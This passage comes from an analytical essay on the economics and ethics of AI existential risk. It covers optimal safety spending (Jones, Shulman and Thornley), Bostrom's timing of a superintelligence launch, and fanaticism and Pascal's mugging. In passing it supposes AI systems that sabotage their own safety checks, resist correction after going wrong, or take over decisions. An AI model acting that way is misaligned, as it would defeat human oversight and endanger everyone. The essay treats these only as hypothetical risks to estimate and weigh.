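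s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that spending 1% more would take a risk of 1% down to 0.9999%. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The result is

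0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In his January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

The full model needs an assumption about how the risk responds to each further dollar:

p(x) = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ax)]

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and a sets how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

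| Case | Optimal spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a risk of 1% | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

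Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. (The average is not itself the best budget, because a government has to pick one sum without knowing which run resembles the real world.)

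Jones repeated these results in slides from August 2025, where he also called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify. The abstract of his published chapter still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the same average and puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones also counts the risk of people using AI to build a virus, so only part of this money would go towards preventing alignment failure.

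### Why tiny risks drop out

At a risk of 0.1%, with everything else at its baseline value, it is best to spend nothing. The first dollar spent on safety improves the consumer's chance of survival by so little that she would rather spend it on consumption. Solving Jones's condition exactly gives a cut-off risk of about 0.24%, below which spending nothing is best.

Counting future people lowers the cut-off. In Jones's last case, which adds one future generation as large as today's population, the cut-off is about 0.06%, and a risk of 0.1% justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year. If the consumer instead valued the future at 1,000 world-years, as a discount rate of 0.1% implies, the cut-off would be roughly 0.007%. At a million world-years, it would be about one in 14 million.

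Tiny reductions in extinction risk have large expected value mainly because of the far future, so counting only people now alive removes most of that value. Bostrom valued a 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk at a hundred million lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same reduction saves 80 lives in expectation.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety. Their model offers little support for the narrower claim that benefits to living people alone justify such spending, because its decision-maker is a planner who acts for humanity's long-run welfare.

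### Are the percentages too high?

Jones's percentages are inconsistent with his own $100,000 calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $136,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000 to each person, about a quarter of what it would cost.

The cause appears to be that the model compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year. If the cost covered all ten years, each recommended level of spending would require a risk ten times as high. Spending 15.8% of GDP would then be best for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. For risks below about 2.4%, the best amount would be zero. The 1.8% from the short formula is likewise a single payment of about $1,000 a person, equivalent to 0.18% of consumption a year for a decade.

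With this correction, someone who accepts the AI Impacts survey's median risk of 10% can still justify spending on the scale that Jones describes, but someone who puts the risk at 1% can't unless safety work is more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. It may well be, since his baseline implies that $400 billion would reduce a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, a poor return for the first and presumably best projects.

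### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of programmes instead of a curve. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities for the next century from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

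They estimate that their package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 percentage point lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
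4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, whose share of the benefits is worth $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if only their interests count. Shulman and Thornley think that 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

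Most of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic, but the result depends on the value placed on a life. When Shulman and Thornley instead value each healthy year of life at $100,000, the benefit of a 0.1-point cut falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be half as much, and the package would fail a cost-benefit test unless it cut the risk further.

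AI accounts for very little of the package. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only made another Covid-19 less likely, so they do not depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. The AI work does depend on such forecasts, but its share of the cost is so small that it could be justified on its own. On the same pessimistic figures, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

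### What a democracy can ask for

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. They think the longtermist argument would justify policies too extreme for a democratic government to adopt. If the loss of all future people would be an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a tiny reduction in the risk. Voters would remove a government that acted on this argument. Such a government might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, and it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

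They add that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Most of the best ways to prevent extinction are also good ways to save living people, so an ordinary analysis would justify funding them. Further spending achieves less and less, partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus spreads and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point more.

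Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive and rebuild would fail the ordinary test, since they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year. A study they cite by Schubert, Caviola and Faber suggests that this willingness can grow, since the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

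The political argument is convincing against a government that gives the far future overwhelming weight. It does not rule out giving later people some weight while limiting what the living have to sacrifice, as Parfit suggested. The claim that longtermists would lose little is also weaker than it sounds. If the ordinary policy left even 0.1 percentage point of avoidable risk in place and V were 1,000 world-years, the expected loss would equal a year of life for everyone alive.

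### Does money reduce the risk?

All of these results depend on how much safety a given sum buys, which nobody has measured. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari's response to Jones at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025, has two question marks beside the effectiveness value of 0.01. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This explains the estimate well but provides little evidence for it.

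For $400 billion, Shulman and Thornley expect at least 20 times the risk reduction that Jones's baseline gives, and over 100 times on their preferred estimate. Their figures also cover pandemics and nuclear war, where governments have a clearer idea of what to buy. The best response to such different guesses is to work backwards, as with the $33 billion programme, and ask whether a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe is believable. That seems a modest requirement for a programme with a definite task, such as testing whether AI systems sabotage their own safety checks. A vague programme might have no effect, or even do harm if its results mainly helped companies build more capable systems.

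It is also unclear what hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. Shulman and Thornley found uses for $10 billion over a decade, and they put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Jones's 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and there are not enough trained researchers to use that much money.

Much more could be spent on computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that at first uses 50% of its computing power to make its systems more capable, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers every later risk, so computing power used for it does more good early than late. In one scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services over the year and a half in which the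 company develops systems that surpass the best human experts. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. If a life is valued at $10 million, the smaller fall would be worth $1.1 million to each American. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

Slowing AI development is another way to pay for safety, because people forgo income, but it makes the safety budget harder to define. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so Jones's consumer can't really choose her safety spending separately from the pace of development. US investment in AI was itself only about 1% of GDP when he spoke.

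### Is extinction just a very large number of deaths?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000 that affect some people and not others. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept such a risk would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large, because she may not have the money. This is a good reason to distrust the $100,000 figure, but a weaker reason to distrust the value placed on a particular programme, because a cut of 0.001 percentage point is well within the range of risks that people accept or avoid at work.

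Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. For a purely selfish consumer it is, because she dies in either case. Most people would also lose their children and whatever they hoped would outlast them, so a figure based on selfish choices is probably too low. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They suggest the same applies to deaths in a nuclear winter or from an engineered plague.

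A more serious gap for alignment failure is that estimates based on the value of a statistical life don't count permanent disempowerment. If nobody died, they would put the loss at zero. Lashkari gives mass unemployment and the concentration of power as other catastrophes that need not cause deaths.

Jones also uses Covid-19 to argue for heavy spending. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid was visibly killing people, and that everyone knew the countermeasures and their costs. He thinks climate change may be a better comparison, and puts US spending on it at roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

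The pandemic also provides a test of the method. With two colleagues, Jones calculated in 2020 that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid Covid completely, assuming that it killed 0.44% of the population. They actually gave up about 4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that 4% brought only partial protection, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the public will accept as much spending as the formula justifies.

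Doubts about the probability are easier to accommodate. Lashkari lists biases that could distort expert surveys, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Anyone who shares these doubts can use a lower p. If the calculation counts only living people, the recommended spending falls to zero once p is low enough.

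Finally, Jones's consumer decides once and learns nothing more. Lashkari notes that in reality people will learn about the danger while deciding how far to adopt AI. If good evidence is likely to arrive within a few years, it makes sense to delay the largest commitments and first fund research into how large the risk is. But in Gan's model, spending early is better because safety knowledge acquired at the start protects against everything that comes later, so waiting for better evidence could mean missing the period when the money would do the most good.

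## When does the same arithmetic favour building advanced AI sooner?

So far advanced AI has appeared in the calculations mainly as a source of loss. It could also bring enormous gains, and expected value reasoning has to count those too. Let W be the value of the future if nobody ever builds such a system, and S its value if somebody builds one and it works as intended. If extinction counts as zero, building has the higher expected value whenever

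(1 − p) × S > W, or p < 1 − W/S

If success would make the future twice as valuable, building advanced AI is worth any risk of failure below 50%. If success would add only 1%, the limit is about 1%. Large stakes can therefore favour either speed or caution, depending on how much value success would add and whose future is counted.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied this reasoning to people who are alive today. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He then supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would let medicine stop ageing. Everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence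 at once therefore gives people more expected years than never launching it, provided that the chance of its killing everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve.

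The 97% depends on the very long life. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on counting the thousandth year as fully as the first. A constant yearly chance of death m adds to the discount rate ρ, just as the yearly risk of extinction did for humanity's future, so the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ). Forty remaining years correspond to a death rate of 2.5%, so with m₀ for the death rate now and m₁ for the rate after success, the limit at a discount rate of 3% is

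1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ) = 1 − 3.07/5.5 = 44%

(Bostrom does not state this limit. It is a calculation from his formulas.) At a discount rate of 0.1%, the limit is 93%.

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even though their expected years would stay the same. Bostrom therefore also tries a version in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many. With his middle setting for this effect and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the limit drops only to 93%.

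### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, but some of them will die before the launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage of itself each year, and the best moment to launch comes when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

where r is the yearly rate at which the risk falls. The table applies his formula without discounting and gives the best delay in years.

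| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4.6 |

Most of the optimal delays in the model are short. If safety improves very slowly, people die waiting for almost no benefit, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done. Waits of more than a decade make sense only when the risk starts out very high and progress is fairly slow. But a short delay can still leave a high risk. The optimal time to launch in the model is when the risk reaches 19% if it falls by 10% a year, or 32% if it falls by 5% a year.

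Discounting usually favours a later launch because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that success would bring more than the value of the next few decades. Bostrom found that the effect reverses if life after success is much better than life now, since an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. The next table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

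| Life after success | No discounting | Discount rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

The model probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. His constant death rate of 2.5% implies 200 million. It gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to survive a ten-year wait. If the death rate in the formula is 0.8% and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best moment to launch comes at a risk of about 6%, not 19%. (That figure would rise somewhat as today's population aged.)

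Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to move fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. After a few weeks or months, the easiest problems would be solved and progress would slow. Under the strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, it is also worth hurrying the earlier stage to reach the period of fast safety research sooner.

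In one version of the model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

These results are averages over people with different interests. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose and may not survive a long wait, so she should prefer an earlier launch than a healthy young person with a comfortable life would. Bostrom argues that a society giving extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster than his basic models recommend.

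### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the same trade-off from an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. By his own later summary, he argued there that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

Suppose that humanity would last a billion years and that superintelligence would improve every year of it. Each year of delay would then reduce the total value by at most a billionth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would preserve a hundredth of that value, which would justify a delay of up to ten million years. This assumes no discounting and no other danger during the delay, but the conclusion would hold under much less favourable assumptions.

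The two views differ so much because they treat deaths during the wait differently. In the 2026 model, a woman who dies a year before the launch loses 1,400 years of life, and the people born after her do not count. On the impersonal view, the people born after her can enjoy the benefits instead. Her death is still a loss, but only extinction reduces the number of good lives in the distant future.

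Near-zero discounting therefore favours speed if only existing people count, and caution on the impersonal view. For existing people choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it, the only large benefit in the far future is the long life that success would bring. Counting that benefit in full raises the acceptable risk from 44% to 97%. On the impersonal view, humanity has a long future even if superintelligence arrives a century late. A low discount rate makes losing that future much worse, while a few years' delay still matters very little.

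If life after success would be far better than life now, a lower discount rate favours waiting on both views, but much more strongly on the impersonal one. Suppose the risk of failure is 20%, life after success is ten times as good, and other extinction risks are 2% per century before the launch and 0.1% afterwards. At a discount rate of 3%, waiting another year is worth it for existing people if it lowers the risk of failure by at least 4.1 percentage points, and on the impersonal view if it lowers it by at least 2.1. At a discount rate of 0.1%, those thresholds fall to 2.1 and 0.09 points. The threshold for existing people stays well above zero because 2.5% of them die each year in the model, whatever the discount rate.

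### Riches are worth less risk than longer lives

Before developing the safety-spending model described in the previous section, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The paper begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but also carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year, and that multiple rises as people get richer. People should stop using the AI once the multiple reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing that value then offsets a 10% gain in consumption.

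How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, called η in Ramsey's rule and γ (gamma) by Jones. If γ is 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of ending humanity. If γ is 2, it is best to run it for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, it is best never to switch it on, even when γ is 1.

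When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, an average American's wellbeing is now 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. Since ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway, an AI that made everybody infinitely rich tomorrow would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a risk that people take once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

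| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, a doubled lifespan justifies a far larger risk than infinite wealth does. Both the risk and the benefit are changes in people's chances of survival, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. The formula that gave 44% for Bostrom's model explains most of the result. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even if nobody's income changes.

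A lower discount rate can again either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the far future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. The 91% depends on his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, doubling lifespans only doubles the population, and the highest acceptable risk without discounting is 50%.

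Both figures assume that the planner adopts AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and someone who barely discounts the future loses little by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses and 2% growth without AI to Jones's first model. In his examples, a six-month pause cuts AI's yearly risk of 1% by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause improves the outcome only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while in some other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%.

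Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious verdict in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They divide the future according to whether AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people (probability p₁), whether it takes over the main decisions (p₂), whether its aims are misaligned when it does (p₃), and whether an initially aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). Extinction or permanent disempowerment then has a probability of

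p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

As an illustration, if all four probabilities are 50%, the danger is 19% and the chance of an AI takeover that goes well is 6%. If they are 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, the danger is 15% and the chance of a good takeover is 65%. Two people who roughly agree on p can therefore disagree completely about whether the gamble is attractive. Growiec and Prettner also expect the largest gains, with growth of perhaps 20% to 30% a year, only if people hand over the important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise limit growth. If they are right, people could not get the full benefits without exposing themselves to the danger.

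With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner in their model may prefer not to develop such AI if nobody can eliminate the risk. They find that only unlimited benefits from consumption could reverse this. But their welfare formula includes only consumption and humanity's survival, and does not separately count longer individual lives. In Jones's model, counting longer lives raised the acceptable risk from 5% to 29%. Anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing therefore has a reason to accept more risk than they recommend.

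### Would anyone agree to this?

Bostrom's model has drawn fierce criticism, including from Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the model's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He worries that policymakers and AI executives will take Bostrom's paper as encouragement to hurry.

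Bostrom has answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. It may be one part of a more plausible view, and he finds it useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so his earlier impersonal papers were even further from ordinary politics. That may be true, but spending less on future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

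One reader raised a more damaging objection, based on a footnote in the paper where Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as definitely killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody, while the second leaves 240 million people who could rebuild.

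Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that selecting people to kill may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to a result in which a few live for centuries and the rest die. These differences between the deals are real, but the problem remains, because launching at a high risk can also be the best choice under the later models, as with the 32% above, and people who launch a system that might kill everyone are acting, not just letting technology advance.

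Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's statement that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy is a partial answer, since showing that a gamble is in people's interest does not entitle a company to take it for them. But the comparison is less reassuring when the risk falls on eight billion people who have not been asked.

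Many of them might refuse because they want humanity to continue. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, and argues that grandparents who would wait for the sake of their grandchildren roughly balance young people who would hurry for the sake of their parents. This argument covers only people already alive. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue matters, but leaves it to a separate analysis that takes the impersonal view.

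Even a weak wish to benefit later generations makes the best launch date considerably later. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Existing people would maximise their own life expectancy, at about 774 years, by launching after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

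People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom includes cases in which ordinary medicine or more limited AI lowers the death rate first, and finds that longer delays then make sense. He writes that waiting 50 years for a safer launch could be reasonable if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Critics object that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Some of them add that preserving people's brains after death, in the hope of reviving them later, would reduce the harm from waiting.

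Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a later launch, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. The possibility of such progress deserves more weight than he gives it, because the results are so sensitive to it. If medicine could raise remaining life expectancy to 200 years without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 44% to 12% at a 3% discount rate. With no discounting and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay would grow from 9 years to 24, cutting the risk at launch from 19% to 4%.

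## Why does expected value let tiny probabilities decide?

Most of the calculations so far used probabilities above 0.1%, but p × V applies equally at one in a trillion. If a prize becomes a trillion times less likely and a trillion times larger, its expected value stays the same. Some sacrifices for an unlikely benefit are plainly sensible. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) imagines Kayla, who has a cough that is very probably an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday party in case she has Covid-19 and infects her grandfather. She will probably have disappointed her mother for nothing, but few people would call her unreasonable. Philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning holds at far smaller probabilities, when the stakes are whole worlds.

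### Fanaticism

The standard name for the view that it always holds is fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as follows:

For any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

This follows directly from expected value. The gamble is worth ε × V, which is more than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If v is one world-year and ε is one in a trillion, any prize above a trillion world-years is enough. The only other assumption is that value has no upper limit, so a large enough prize is always possible. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, accept this because each extra happy life adds as much as the one before. Wilkinson points out that many rival views allow unlimited value too. Even someone who cares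 only about average wellbeing has to rank worlds where one blissful life lasts for any length of time.

An enormous but limited future is not enough for fanaticism. Bostrom's billion years on Earth came to about 125 million world-years. Someone who thought no outcome could be better than that would never trade a certain world-year for odds below one in 125 million of a better outcome. She is not a fanatic by Wilkinson's definition, though her choices can still depend on odds of one in 100 million.

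Wilkinson imagines a donor who could give $2,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets and certainly save one life. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue forever. Even if that chance were 1 in 10^100, the research would have the higher expected value.

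Russell also states a negative version, which is closer to the problem of catastrophe. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss so bad that accepting the smaller loss for certain is better than risking the larger one at that probability. It is harder to escape fanaticism here by putting a limit on value, because another year of misery does not seem to matter less after a great many others.

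### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. This notation is shorthand for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

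Yudkowsky was worried about an otherwise attractive theory of probability, which assigns a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its shortest full description is. An extra arrow adds only one symbol to the stranger's threat, which lowers its probability modestly but increases the number of victims beyond comprehension. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An ideal reasoner who followed this theory would face the problem even if she never met a mugger, because she would have to consider all such hypotheses anyway.

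Bostrom's version, also called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), uses ordinary numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do it at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life, which are worth

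1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. He named his probability before he heard the final offer, so the mugger could simply choose a prize large enough to beat it. Payment in happy days also removes the excuse that money matters less to the rich. As Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes, Pascal's utility does not even have to be unlimited, as long as the limit is high enough.

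The objection that the man might equally well reward people who refuse to pay works only if the two possibilities cancel almost exactly. If Pascal thinks a reward for refusing is even 2% less likely than a reward for paying, paying still gets him an expected two happy days in exchange for one.

Kosonen uses a story to challenge a common defence of expected value, that whoever follows it will almost certainly do best in the long run. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads gives humanity an immense number of happy planets, and tails gives everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. Satan returns every fifty years with the same offer, about 20 million times in all, but the chance that the coin ever lands on heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Following expected value, Pascal accepts every time, and humanity suffers for a billion years. Always refusing would almost certainly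 turn out better, so the long-run argument can't support expected value in every case.

Wilkinson answers that moral choices belong to a very large group of agents, and that some of their gambles will eventually succeed if enough of them gamble. That is reasonable when each gamble has a one in a million chance of success. But if the chance is 1 in 10^100, and 100 billion people each took a million independent gambles, the chance that even one succeeded would be about 1 in 10^83. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many agents, but a defence of ordinary expected value arithmetic probably shouldn't have to depend on that.

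### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in reply to Yudkowsky that the victim should doubt her own importance. If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before she looks at any evidence, her chance of being that person should therefore be no more than about 1/N. Suppose she would otherwise give the stranger's story one chance in a billion. The expected number of deaths is then

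N × (1/N) × one in a billion = one billionth of a death

whether he threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3. Naming a larger number no longer helps him.

This penalty is an elegant answer to Yudkowsky's mugger, but it works less well against Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to one man, so there is no crowd to compare him with. A defender of the penalty could count days of experience instead of people, but that would make the theory stranger.

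Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and shows his victim strong evidence of his power. If she initially gave his claim a probability of one in 3^^^^3, no amount of evidence that a human brain can take in would persuade her, which looks more like dogmatism than caution.

The penalty also affects humanity's own future. In Bostrom's billion-year future there are 10^16 people, and the 8 billion now alive are about one in 1.25 million of them. If we multiply the 125 million world-years at stake by our chance of being in such an early and influential generation, we get 100 world-years, or just 8 billion lives of 100 years each. Used this way, the penalty is a form of the doomsday argument, which infers from our being among the first people that there will probably not be vastly more. Philosophers dispute that inference. Anyone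 who uses Hanson's penalty against muggers should say whether they also accept it here.

### The devil's tickets

Giving up expected value is not enough to solve this problem, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night.

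A general version of the argument, with slightly larger steps, has three premises:

1. Whatever the prize and its probability, some larger prize would more than make up for a 1% cut in that probability.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. (This is called transitivity.)
3. Enough 1% cuts will bring any probability below any chosen level above zero.

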